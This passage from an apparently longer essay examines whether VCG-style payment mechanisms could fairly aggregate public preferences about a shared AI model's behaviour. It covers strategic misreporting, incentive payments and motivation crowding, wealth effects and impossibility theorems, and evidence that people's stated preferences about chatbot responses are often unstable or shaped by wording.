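Averages create a different problem. Suppose users choose how blunt the model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer adopts the mean. If 600,000 of them want a 6 and 400,000 want a 4, honest answers produce 5.2. If the second group answers 0 instead, the mean drops to 3.6, which is closer to what they want. Each of them moves the mean by only 0.000004, so each one's gain is tiny. But clicking 0 takes no more effort than clicking 4, so even a tiny gain can be enough reason to lie. Each lie also shifts the mean every time, not only when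 the result is close.

A large population offers little protection against a dishonest labeler on questions that hardly anyone else's feedback addresses. In the worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed, the dishonest labeler exploits a gap where the others' data contain nothing to offset the lie. Feedback on a shared model may have similar gaps wherever few people use the model, such as in a rare language or a narrow specialty.

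The reply also fails for small panels. Under the coin-flip model, a member of a panel of 100 has an 8 percent chance of being decisive. Tideman (1983) tried pivotal charges in real groups of 10 to 60 people, where the same model gives a 10 to 25 percent chance. The charges took some time to use but weren't otherwise difficult. The outcome differed from majority rule in about a tenth of the decisions, and these reversals gained 2.25 percent of the net benefit of deciding efficiently. The charges came to 3.04 percent of that benefit, so if the groups had thrown the money away, they would have done slightly worse than with a simple majority vote.

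Organised groups can also outweigh the usual variation in everyone else's reports. If a thousand of the million participants agree to report +10 each, together they add 10,000 to the total, ten times the usual swing in the sum of the other reports.

### A flat fee so that nobody pays

A developer that wants to keep the charge but not send bills could pay everyone a flat fee large enough to cover it. Payment equivalence allows this lump sum, and honesty remains the best choice because the fee doesn't depend on what the participant reports. Refunding the charge only to the people who owe it would be much cheaper, but it would remove the penalty for lying.

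An honest participant's charge never exceeds what the preferred decision is worth to them. To guarantee that no honest participant ends up out of pocket, the fee paid to each person must equal the largest stake anyone may have. With a million people and stakes of at most $1, the fees cost $1 million per decision. The charges they cover would total about $400 on average under the coin-flip model, and far less if the chance of being decisive is nearer to 1/n. If the form must allow stakes of up to $100, the fees cost $100 million per decision. A fee that covered only the average charge would be a fraction of a cent per person, but in the rare tie half a million people would still owe almost a dollar each.

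The developer also has to decide who gets the fee. A fee paid to all users gives nobody a reason to report, but paying only those who report attracts people who want the money and can earn it by clicking at random or, worse, by using several accounts. Hao and Duan cite research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where a substantial number of workers lied on screening questions about their demographics, experience or devices to get into better-paid tasks. A developer that offered nurses $20 to rate medical answers could expect some of the people who took the offer not to be nurses.

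A fee for taking part can also improve the sample. In the earlier example, the thousand users who would each lose $1 stayed silent because the matter wasn't worth their time. If the developer paid each of them $2 for the minute it took, many would report, and the bad change would fail. But with the ten supporters included, the fees would come to $2,020, far more than the $500 net loss they would prevent. Paying a random sample of a hundred people $5 each would cost only $500. Each person's report would also count for more, which would give them more reason to think carefully but also more to gain by lying. Public processes often recruit and pay people this way.

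An attendance stipend of this kind affects who turns up but gives them no financial reason to say one thing rather than another. A payment gives no such reason if the person would receive the same sum after giving the opposite answer, as with a fixed amount for an evening's discussion. A fixed amount per comparison also gives people no reason to favor either of the two responses, although it encourages them to rush through as many comparisons as they can. Payment does depend on the answer when people receive bonuses for agreeing with other participants or compensation for saying that a change would hurt them.

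### Does money change motives?

So far the argument has rested on the assumption that money adds to people's other reasons without changing them. The same assumption is built into quasilinear utility, since v stays the same whether or not anyone offers a payment. In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss disputed this for blood donation, arguing that paying donors undermines the sense of civic duty that makes them give. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed in their replies that the effect of a price adds to the effect of altruism.

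Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997), in *The Cost of Price Incentives*, tested Titmuss's idea on a decision with much higher stakes than donating blood. In 1993 interviewers asked 305 people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, which was a candidate site. About 51 percent said yes. When the interviewers asked the same people again, adding that parliament would compensate every resident of the host community, acceptance fell to about 25 percent. The offers ranged from roughly $2,200 to $6,500 per person a year, and acceptance was no higher for larger offers than for smaller ones. When the interviewers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

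One weakness of the design is that respondents heard the offer right after answering the unpaid question and may have wondered why money had come up. Still, the result is hard to explain if money simply adds to civic duty. The result bears most directly on plans to compensate people who lose from a change to a shared model. Some of them might have accepted the loss for the common good but would object to selling their consent.

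The best-known evidence on charges comes from a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tracked late pick-ups at these centres for 20 weeks in 1998. When parents came late to collect their children, a teacher had to stay on. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving 10 or more minutes late, then dropped it at the start of week 17. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre per week.

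| | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini attribute this mainly to what parents inferred from the fine. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they could imagine something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. The fine gave them reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst they faced, and they still believed it after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini don't expect every fine to have this effect, and they think a very large one would have kept parents punctual.

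A pivotal charge is meant to act as a price, so an economist might not mind if participants treat it as one. By the mechanism's standards, someone who pays the full cost that their influence imposes on others has done nothing wrong. But in a large population, the expected price is a fraction of a cent. If most users rate honestly because they feel they ought to, telling them that exaggeration has a very low price could remove that sense of obligation and leave only the charge, which is a weaker restraint. Based on the Haifa evidence, abolishing the charge might not restore the sense of obligation.

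That evidence has since become less secure. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people recruited on Mechanical Turk and asked how they would behave. Participants expected to be late less when there was a fine, and their moral and social concerns about lateness didn't shift in the way Gneezy and Rustichini's account suggests. The participants had no child to collect and paid no fine, so this is weaker evidence than a failed replication in real day-care centres would be.

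Trials of vaccination payments are larger and more like an attendance stipend, since they pay people for an act that many regard as a civic duty. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, followed up a 2021 Swedish trial with 5,019 participants, which had offered 1,131 of them about $24 for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine and the rest nothing. The payment raised uptake by 4 percentage points. They then checked vaccination records and two later surveys for harm. People offered the payment were no less likely to get an unpaid second or third dose, and they did not report a weaker sense of civic duty or less trust in those who provided the vaccine. Across 21 outcomes, the study ruled out even small harmful effects. A companion study told some of 3,062 Americans about their own state's payment programme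 and also found no harm.

Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives to Vaccinate*, report a larger benefit from a guaranteed $20, which raised uptake by 13 percentage points at first and 9 in the long run. Vaccination also rose among the participants' relatives. Other trials found less benefit. According to *Policy makers believe money motivates more than it does*, payments for COVID-19 vaccination raised uptake slightly on average, but had no effect in a fairly large share of studies and lowered it in a few.

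Payments may also affect people who don't receive them. *Financial Incentives for COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ternovski, Jilke and colleagues, 2025) studied 41,548 people, nearly the entire adult population of Ravensburg, Germany. At half of the addresses, one adult got a letter offering up to €40 for getting vaccinated at a public event. The offer had no clear effect on those adults, but fewer of the other people at their addresses got booster shots, 154 out of 15,754 compared with 199 out of 15,762 at addresses without an offer. The gap disappeared when the researchers included later events that the letters hadn't mentioned. They suspect that some residents expected the money to draw long queues and put off their visit to avoid them, which would have little to do with civic duty.

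The strongest recent evidence on Titmuss's side comes from *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (Huynh, Jacinto and Huynh, 2025), a survey of 513 vaccine-hesitant adults in Los Angeles County. One group answered whether they would consider a free vaccination. The other group first considered offers of $500, $100 and $50, then answered the same question. Huynh and colleagues estimate that 14 percent of all participants would have considered a free vaccination if nobody had mentioned money, but declined it once they had thought about a payment. Considering the offers also made people more likely to doubt that the vaccine was safe and that they had a responsibility to take it. But some people in the second group may have said no because zero looked poor next to $500, an anchoring effect that Huynh and colleagues acknowledge. The survey also measured only what people said they would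 consider, whereas the Swedish study had records of second doses.

On balance, the vaccination trials make it unlikely that a modest stipend does much to weaken most people's civic motives, although it may backfire with people who already distrust whoever offers it. *It Remains an Open Question Whether Financial Incentives for Vaccination Diminish Trust* points out that people already trusted the vaccine when the Swedish and American studies began, and that paying people to take a newly approved one might look like a warning. If an AI company paid citizens to comment on its unreleased model, that would be closer to paying people to take a newly approved vaccine.

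None of the vaccination trials charged anyone for influence. Tideman's groups did. Many members appreciated a process that took account of how strongly people felt, but others strongly resisted giving up the principle of one person, one vote.

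## What if money is worth more to some participants than to others?

Even if participants agreed to pay, and paying did not change their motives, a VCG mechanism would still compare their wishes in units of money. According to a Stanford GSB article on the economist Mohammad Akbarpour's work, the standard approach assumes that $100 means as much to Bill Gates as to a family about to lose its home.

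Quasilinear models usually assume that a unit of money does as much good for B as for A, and that it matters as much to A after paying 25 as before. If money does more good for B than for A, everyone still has reason to be honest, but the mechanism may approve changes that do more harm than good. If money matters more to A as A pays, being honest may leave A worse off.

### A change that passes and does harm

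In the original example, the change was worth +30 to A, -20 to B and -5 to C. Suppose B is poor, so a unit of money is worth four units of welfare to B and one to A or C.

| | Value in money | Welfare per unit of money | Value in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | 1 | +30 |
| B | -20 | 4 | -80 |
| C | -5 | 1 | -5 |
| Total | +5 | | -55 |

The mechanism uses only the values in money, so it makes the change, and welfare falls by 55 even before A pays the charge.

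Everyone has reported truthfully. B could block the change by paying 25, but that would reduce B's welfare by 100 units to avoid a loss of 80. B always makes the same choices as a richer person who would lose 20. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) covers this case. If a participant's utility is v − αz, where z is the payment and α is a fixed weight on money, VCG remains truthful even if each participant has a different α.

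They also describe a weighted VCG mechanism that could correct the decision. It multiplies each participant's report by a weight and divides their charge by the same weight. If B's weight is 4 and the others' weights are 1, the weighted total is -55 and the change fails. B pays 25/4, or 6.25, for blocking it. Reporting honestly is still B's best choice, as long as nothing B reports can affect the weight.

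The developer therefore can't find the weight by asking. Everyone would claim that money was especially valuable to them, and no pattern of choices would show which claims were false. Dworczak reaches the same conclusion in *Inequality and Market Design* about a designer who wants to favour people in greater need. The designer can use only the statistical link between need and willingness to pay, along with any facts that are already public. Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) allow for a publicly observed label on each person in *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*. A developer might use a participant's country as the label, but that would give a rich person in a poor country too much weight.

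The weight of 4 is also partly an ethical judgment. Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2018), in *Redistribution through Markets*, point out that a person's choices show only how they trade money against other things. Anyone who says that a unit of money matters more for B than for A has to decide how much each person's gains should count, and giving everyone a weight of 1 is also such a decision.

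### Equal standing in a public decision

Willingness to pay depends on how much someone wants a thing and on how much money they have. Suppose an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone with ten times the wealth. That person would pay about ten times as much for the same small benefit, and VCG would count their report as heavily as ten reports from poorer people who care just as much. High willingness to pay can still indicate need, but *Redistribution Through Market Segmentation* (2024) shows that it does so only when differences in taste outweigh differences in income.

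A VCG charge depends on what the other participants would pay, so overriding poor people is cheap. This weakens the defense that wealthy participants pay for their extra influence. A pays 25 to override B and C. If B had as much money as A and suffered the same loss of welfare, B would report -80, and A would have to pay 85 for a change worth 30 to A.

This conflicts with the usual idea of a public decision, in which every citizen has the same standing. Elections give a rich voter and a poor voter one vote each, and the law forbids them to trade votes even if both would gain. Someone who loses an election can at least accept that more people wanted the other result, but under VCG they may have lost because the other side had more money. This is worse with a shared model, because the loser can't have a different version.

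The objection applies even if nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's, because it concerns how people acquire influence, whatever the result. It is much weaker for departments of a company, which have no claim to an equal say in what the company buys.

Equal votes also have a drawback, because they ignore how strongly people feel. Wealth affects politics even without a formal price, for example through lobbying, but a public body that adopted VCG would write the advantage of wealth into its own rules. It could record strength of feeling without doing so, for instance by giving everyone the same number of votes or points to allocate.

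### Compensation and taxes

Economists have a well-known defence of adding up values in money, the Kaldor-Hicks criterion. It counts a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do. A gains 30, so A could pay B 20 and C 5 and still be 5 better off.

A payment of 20 to B would restore all 80 units of B's lost welfare, and the three together would gain 5 instead of losing 55. VCG doesn't make that payment. A developer who passed A's charge on to the losers would reward them for exaggerating their losses.

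A more ambitious defence is that the mechanism should maximise total value in money, and the government should then correct the distribution of wealth through taxes and benefits. The argument relies on the second welfare theorem, under which a society can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth first and then letting competitive markets work.

Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour reply that the theorem fails when the planner can't observe people's circumstances and can't force them to take part. They begin with a simple market with equal numbers of buyers and sellers. Each seller has one item, each buyer wants one, and people's values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Money is worth more to the sellers than to the buyers.

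Suppose money is worth four times as much to sellers as to buyers. The price that balances supply and demand is 0.2, and 80 percent of the sellers sell. If the planner instead sets the price at 0.5, all the sellers want to sell but only half of them find a buyer. Total welfare still rises from 0.64 to 0.875 per pair of buyer and seller, because moving more money to sellers adds more welfare than the lost trades remove.

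In their full model, Dworczak and colleagues find that the best policy may be to tax trades and give the proceeds to the poorer side of the market. If inequality among the sellers is large enough, the best policy may also include a price so high that some sellers can't sell. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, includes such results among the developments in market design since 2021.

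The planner in that model has no control over income tax, so a critic could still say that a better tax would make the intervention unnecessary. Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, let the planner choose the income tax as well. They prove that the planner should leave markets for goods alone if three conditions hold:

- People's tastes don't affect how much an extra unit of income is worth to them.
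- How much weight society gives a person depends on their ability to earn, and not on their tastes.
- Tastes are statistically independent of the ability to earn.

If any of these fails, intervening in the market can improve on income tax alone. The third could easily fail for preferences about AI. For example, people on low incomes who struggle to see a doctor might want more direct medical answers from a chatbot than other people do. In any case, an AI developer doesn't set taxes.

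These papers study goods that people buy separately, so their remedies don't apply directly to a shared model, because nobody can ration its behaviour by giving it to half the population. Their general argument still applies, because the developer also lacks information about who needs what and can't rely on somebody else to compensate the losers.

Inequality doesn't always justify giving up prices, though. In Dworczak's simplest case, where people's willingness to pay is evenly spread and everyone gets an equal share of the revenue, selling at a single price is best unless people at some level of willingness to pay deserve, on average, more than twice the typical weight. That is unlikely if tastes explain most of the differences in what people would pay. The planner also has to know how people's values and the worth of money to them vary together, and *Obstacles to Redistribution Through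 Markets and One Solution* shows that demand data alone can't reveal this.

### When A cannot afford the charge

Honesty becomes a problem when what participants have to pay affects what they want. If everyone's money has the same weight again but A has only 10 to spend, an honest report of +30 means the change goes ahead and A owes 25. The developer could accept 10, but then A could impose a loss of 25 on the others for 10, and everyone else would have a reason to claim they can't pay.

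With only two options, A still has a safe strategy, which is to report the most A can pay. A then gets the change if the charge is 10 or less and otherwise pays nothing. Ma and colleagues show that VCG works this way for two options whenever utility falls continuously as the payment rises. But A's report is now based on what A can pay rather than what the change is worth to A. In the example, the total falls to -15 and the change fails, although it would help A more than it would hurt the others.

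With three options, A may have no safe report. Suppose the developer can leave the model alone, make a modest change worth 15 to A, or make a full change worth 30. The charge for each option depends on the others' reports. The table compares A's gain, after paying the charge, under two possible reports.

| Charge for modest and full change | A reports 15 and 30 (true values) | A reports 10 and 10 (most A can pay) |
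|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | Full change, gain of 22 | Modest change, gain of 12 |
| 3 and 12 | Full change, bill A can't pay | Modest change, gain of 12 |

Reporting true values works better for A in the first case, and reporting ability to pay works better in the second. A could get the best result in both by reporting 5 and 12. But if the charges were 6 and 50, that report would leave the model unchanged, and A would miss a modest change that was worth 15 to A and priced at 6. No single report is best against everything the others might report, so A has to guess what they will do.

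A wealth effect occurs when a change in how much money someone has changes what they would pay for a decision. A fixed spending limit is an extreme case, but milder wealth effects cause the same difficulty. As Sinn noted, citizens whose demand depends on their income can't work out what they want, let alone report it, until they know how much they will have to pay. Under VCG, that payment depends on other people's reports.

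### From small wealth effects to dictatorship

Replacing VCG with another truthful mechanism may not help. In *Social Choice for Agents with General Utilities* (2016), Ma, Meir and Parkes extended the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to rules that can charge money. They proved that if two participants choose among three or more options, and their utility may fall with payment in any continuous way, dictatorship is the only truthful mechanism that meets some mild requirements. They left open whether the same holds for larger groups.

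Their 2018 paper covers any number of participants and identifies "parallel" preferences as the property of quasilinear utility that matters. A participant's preferences are parallel if the extra amount they would pay to get one option instead of another doesn't depend on what they already have to pay. Quasilinear preferences are parallel, and so are B's when money is worth four times as much to B. A's preferences with a budget of 10 are not parallel, because A would pay 10 more for the full change if the modest one were free, but only 2 more if the modest one already cost 8.

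The table gives the conditions of the three theorems. All three concern truthful mechanisms that choose among at least three options and use lotteries only to break ties.

| Theorem | Preferences the mechanism must allow for | Further requirements | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, two participants | Any utility that falls continuously with payment | An option that everyone likes best wins at no charge; participants never receive money | Dictatorship |
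| 2018, main result | All quasilinear preferences, plus at least one that isn't parallel for all but one participant | Any option can win; honest participants do no worse than getting their worst option free; participants never receive money | Fixed-price dictatorship |
| 2018, two slopes | Utility that falls in a straight line, at one of two rates for each option | Any option can win | Fixed-price dictatorship |

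In a fixed-price dictatorship, one participant, chosen in advance, picks from a list of options with fixed prices. The other participants' reports can matter only when the dictator is indifferent between options.

The proofs rely on the fact that every truthful mechanism gives each participant a price for each option, based only on the others' reports, and must select an option that is everyone's favourite at their own prices. Otherwise somebody could gain by lying. VCG sets A's prices from the losses of B and C. If B's loss from an option depends on what B pays, A's prices should depend on B's payment, but that payment depends on A's report. Ma and colleagues prove that no other set of prices avoids this problem for every possible combination of preferences.

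The two-slopes theorem applies however small the difference in what money is worth to a participant under different options. For example, a unit of money might be worth 1 under some options and 1.01 under others. This could happen if one version of the model sent people to a doctor, because those who paid for the appointment would have slightly less money left. By contrast, a fourfold difference between B and A doesn't undermine truthfulness, as long as B's rate is the same under every option.

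However, a tiny departure from quasilinear utility creates only a tiny reason to lie. If the rates are 1 and 1.01 and nobody pays more than 25, treating both rates as 1.005 misstates a participant's utility by at most 0.125. A participant could then gain at most 0.25 by lying to a VCG mechanism, when the stakes are 20 or 30. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but an approximate one may be enough for a developer. Ma, Meir and Parkes suggested in 2016 that researchers look for weaker guarantees, because they thought most realistic preferences would not be parallel.

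The main theorem also allows an alternative to dictatorship. If at least two participants are certain to have parallel preferences, a weighted VCG mechanism can count only their reports. Because it would ignore everyone else's, it would be poorly suited to consulting the public.

### Truthful mechanisms without quasilinear utility

*Mechanism design without quasilinearity* (Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa, 2020) may seem to contradict these theorems. It describes truthful mechanisms that use money when utility isn't quasilinear, and its results cover sets of preferences very close to the quasilinear ones.

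They model one participant and hold everyone else's reports fixed. They prove that if the set of possible preferences is rich enough, a mechanism is truthful exactly when it meets two conditions. First, the payment depends only on which option wins. Second, the mechanism is monotone. If one report leads to option *a* and another leads to option *b* at a certain price, then starting from *b* at that price, a person with the first set of preferences must be willing to pay at least as much for *a* as a person with the second.

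A shop with fixed prices meets both conditions. Each customer picks what they like best at the posted prices and has no reason to misrepresent their tastes, whatever their budget. An auction can work similarly when each bidder wants at most one item, because different bidders can end up with different things.

Participants in a decision about a shared model all get the same option. Each participant's prices must satisfy the conditions that Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa establish for a truthful mechanism, and all the participants must also prefer the same option at their different prices. Under the assumptions of Ma, Meir and Parkes, only fixed-price dictatorship achieves this, and it is a bad way to make a shared decision. It meets both conditions for truthfulness, so the two sets of results are consistent.

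Kazumura and colleagues also found that without quasilinear utility, each decision rule has at most one set of payments that keeps people honest. This leaves a designer even less freedom than payment equivalence, which at least allows a flat fee. Paying people a flat fee makes them richer, which may change which option they want. The effect is probably negligible for a fee of a few dollars, but it might matter for the large fees that would guarantee nobody loses money.

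### When the assumption is close enough

Quasilinear utility is a reasonable approximation when payments are small compared with what people have. Dworczak and colleagues use this reasoning in their own model, assuming that the market is too small a part of the economy to change anyone's wealth much. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, that value rises by about 0.25 percent for someone who pays $25 out of $10,000, but doubles for someone who pays $25 out of their last $50.

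Charges for rating a chatbot would usually be so small that wealth effects would give users little reason to lie about a single decision. Charges for many decisions at once could add up, and a participant with a tight budget would then have to consider those decisions together. Splitting one large choice into several yes-or-no questions therefore doesn't always restore a safe strategy.

Businesses fit the assumption fairly well too. A company that wants to maximise profit has reason to treat a dollar the same whatever its source, and it can often borrow if a purchase is worth more than the cash it has. A hospital with a fixed annual budget fits less well, because it may be unable to pay for a change that would benefit its patients greatly. Kazumura and colleagues note that their results do not directly cover strict spending limits.

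Keeping payments small does not correct the weight that VCG gives to wealth. Even if the stakes were a few cents, B would report a quarter of what a richer person with the same loss of welfare would report. The same problem arises if one hospital has less money than another and so bids less for patients whose needs are just as great.

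## Do participants have settled preferences that a mechanism can describe in advance?

Participants can report their preferences honestly only if they know what they want and the designer's form lets them express it. The designer has to list the possible decisions and choose the type space (the set of preferences to allow for) before anyone fills in the form. In the example with A, B and C, the possible decisions are to make the change or not, and a type is a single number.

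### What the designer has to assume

When there are more decisions, designers often keep the form short by assuming a pattern in people's values. Suppose a developer is choosing how cautiously a shared model should answer questions about medicine doses. The model can state the dose (level 0), state it with a warning (level 1) or refer the questioner to a pharmacist (level 2). Each participant enters one number, w, for the value of each extra step of caution, and the developer takes the three levels to be worth 0, w and 2w to that participant. This works for people who want as much caution as possible or as little as possible, but not for participant D, who values the warning at 10 and the other two levels at 0.

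D's best report depends on what the others want, which D has to guess. If the others' total values for the three levels are 0, 3 and 5, D can get the warning by entering -2.5, and pays 2. If their totals are 4, 3 and 0, D can get it by entering +2, and pays 1. Neither report gains D anything in the other case. VCG is still truthful for everyone whose preferences fit the form.

Mechanisms learned from data have a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews auctions designed by training neural networks. Researchers penalise the network whenever a bidder in the training data could gain by lying. But truthfulness has to hold for every possible type of bidder, so it can fail when real bidders differ from those in the data.

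If a mechanism makes honesty each participant's best choice whatever the others report, the designer doesn't need to know what participants believe about each other. The designer does need to know this if honesty only has to be best on average, as in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism, which balances the budget. Each participant pays the average loss their report would cause the others, calculated from beliefs the designer assumes everyone shares.

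Suppose A values a change at +15, and B, the only other participant, would lose either 10 or 20. The designer believes there is a 90 percent chance that B would lose 10. If A reports 15, the change goes ahead only when B's loss is 10, and A pays 9. If A reports 25, the change always goes ahead, and A pays 11. A also receives whatever B pays, but A's report doesn't affect that amount. The table shows A's average gain.

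| | A reports 15 (honest) | A reports 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A shares the designer's beliefs | 4.5 | 4 |
| A thinks B's two possible losses equally likely | -1.5 | 4 |

In the second row A exaggerates, and the change goes ahead even if B loses 20. The designer can rule this out only by knowing what A believes.

### Types for a language model

A type gets much larger when the decision is how to train a language model. In the model Sun and colleagues use, a type includes a score for every possible response to a prompt, up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, too many for anyone to write down a score for each.

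The scores must also be normalised so that either they add up to 1 or the highest equals 1. If the highest equals 1, every group member's favourite response is worth exactly one unit of money to them. Someone who cares ten times as much as others about medical answers cannot report this.

A common way to shrink the type is to describe responses by a short list of known features and assume that a person's reward is a weighted sum of them:

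```
R(q, y) = w_1·φ_1(q, y) + ... + w_k·φ_k(q, y)
```

Here q is the prompt, y is the response, each φ measures one feature, and the weights w are the person's type. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses this approach to predict whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. In one run, a language model used a sample of people's choices to propose 12 features, including how far a response made unwarranted assumptions about the user. The researchers then estimated the weights statistically.

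The resulting function correctly predicted 72.8 percent of choices by people whose data wasn't used to build it, counting only cases where the person had called one response "much better". It used the same weights for everyone, so some of the errors probably reflect differences between people. But few people could state their own weight on "unwarranted assumptions" if a developer asked.

Developers therefore infer types from comparisons or ratings. This works only if people's answers come from preferences that they actually have.

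### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that many answers don't reflect settled preferences. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated, which suggested that many had no stable opinion. Survey researchers call answers given without a stable opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

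Psychologists have found that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever comes to mind. People make different choices about the same treatment depending on whether its description mentions a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent mortality rate. They may also choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in two datasets. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where the same person gave identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected these cases because they were inconsistent, so the proportions don't indicate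 how common non-attitudes are in the full data.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. For 16.7 percent of the paired ratings, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a rating of 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other version.

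This inconsistency didn't cancel out in the average, because the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a shift of this size as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, but 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

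They also report that, in simulated panels of five annotators, filtering flips the majority verdict for 18.6 percent of prompts when the question is whether the prompt is harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

The consistency measure also has a weakness. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random prompts. Someone who rates every self-harm prompt 100 counts as consistent, while someone who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones may not. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

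A VCG mechanism cannot distinguish a non-attitude from a real preference. Suppose C has no firm view of the change in the original example, and writes -15 instead of -5 because the wording of the question emphasized the risks. The change then fails, and C owes 10 for an opinion C might not hold the next day.

### The same question on another day

The clearest evidence on stability comes from moral questions about who should get a kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two fictional patients who differed in such things as the years of life they would gain and the time they had already waited. Participants made these choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs came up repeatedly. In the larger of two studies, only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer. Participants stuck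 to their usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 percent of the time on pairs where people disagreed.

People don't seem to change their answers out of haste, since on the controversial pairs they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were less stable when a statistical model of the person's choices rated the two patients about equally, which suggests that people waver mostly on close decisions.

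Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for an imaginary participant who always followed the same rules. Models of two different people, each trained on all of one person's sessions, agreed 73 percent of the time. A developer who surveyed someone once would learn a type that described that person noticeably less well on another day.

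In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Models were also less accurate at predicting the choices of the least stable participants.

Preferences about chatbot responses may be even less stable. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

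Some of this wavering is harmless. A person who is nearly indifferent loses little whichever option wins, and the formula that theorists use for RLHF treats mixed choices as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably read it this way when someone picks one response in 75 percent of contexts. But the formula can't distinguish that person from someone who has no opinion or is responding to the wording or order of the options.

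### When the question creates the answer

The proof that VCG is truthful compares an honest report with a lie under the same value function v, so it assumes that v exists before the developer asks and doesn't change with the wording of the question. Suppose someone would write +10 after reading that a new version gives the right dose 90 percent of the time, and -5 after reading that it gives the wrong dose 10 percent of the time. Both answers are sincere, so a charge that deters lying can't select between them, and the developer's wording partly determines which one the person gives.

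Two developers could run the same truthful mechanism with different wording and reach opposite decisions, and participants may have to live with the shared model for months. This is a problem even if a person's type is defined as whatever they want at the moment they answer, so that nobody would gain, by their own standards at that moment, from writing something else.

Deliberation makes the problem worse because it is meant to change people's views. If a developer collects reports before a discussion, the decision ignores what people learn from it. If the developer collects them afterwards, the guarantee covers only the final reports, not what people say to each other beforehand. In the original example, A would gain by persuading B that the change would cost B 5 instead of 20, since A's charge would fall from 25 to 10. Every final report could be honest even if A had misled B.

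Later views may not be better than earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which come from reflection or new values, from those caused by tiredness or lapses in attention. In their study, some participants came to rely on fewer factors over time, while others seemed to vary at random. A developer can't tell from choices alone why someone changed their mind, and so can't tell whether to use the earlier view, the later one or neither.

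An economist might reply that deliberation changes what people know but not their basic preferences. On this view, B always wanted reliable answers and has only learned how reliable the new version is. B's type then stays fixed, but B's value for the change depends on what other people know.

### Values that depend on what others know

Economists call values private if each person's value for a decision depends only on their own information, and interdependent if it also depends on other people's. The VCG proof assumes private values.

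Suppose a proposed change would let a model state medicine doses. A citizen would gain 10 if the doses are reliable and lose 30 if they aren't. The citizen thinks the doses are 80 percent likely to be reliable, so they value the change at +2 (0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 30). A pharmacist who has tested the model may have found errors that would lower the citizen's estimate to 60 percent, making the change worth -6. The citizen's honest report of +2 would then count in favor of a change they would reject if they knew about those errors.

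The developer could ask the pharmacist for the evidence and recalculate the citizen's value, but this gives the pharmacist a reason to lie. Suppose the change would cost the pharmacist 4 in lost business, and the tests support the 80 percent estimate. If the pharmacist reports this honestly, the citizen's value is +2, the total is -2 and the change fails. The pharmacist then pays 2 for overriding the citizen. If the pharmacist instead claims that the tests support only 60 percent, the change still fails and the pharmacist pays nothing. The VCG proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on participants being unable to influence the best result available to the others.

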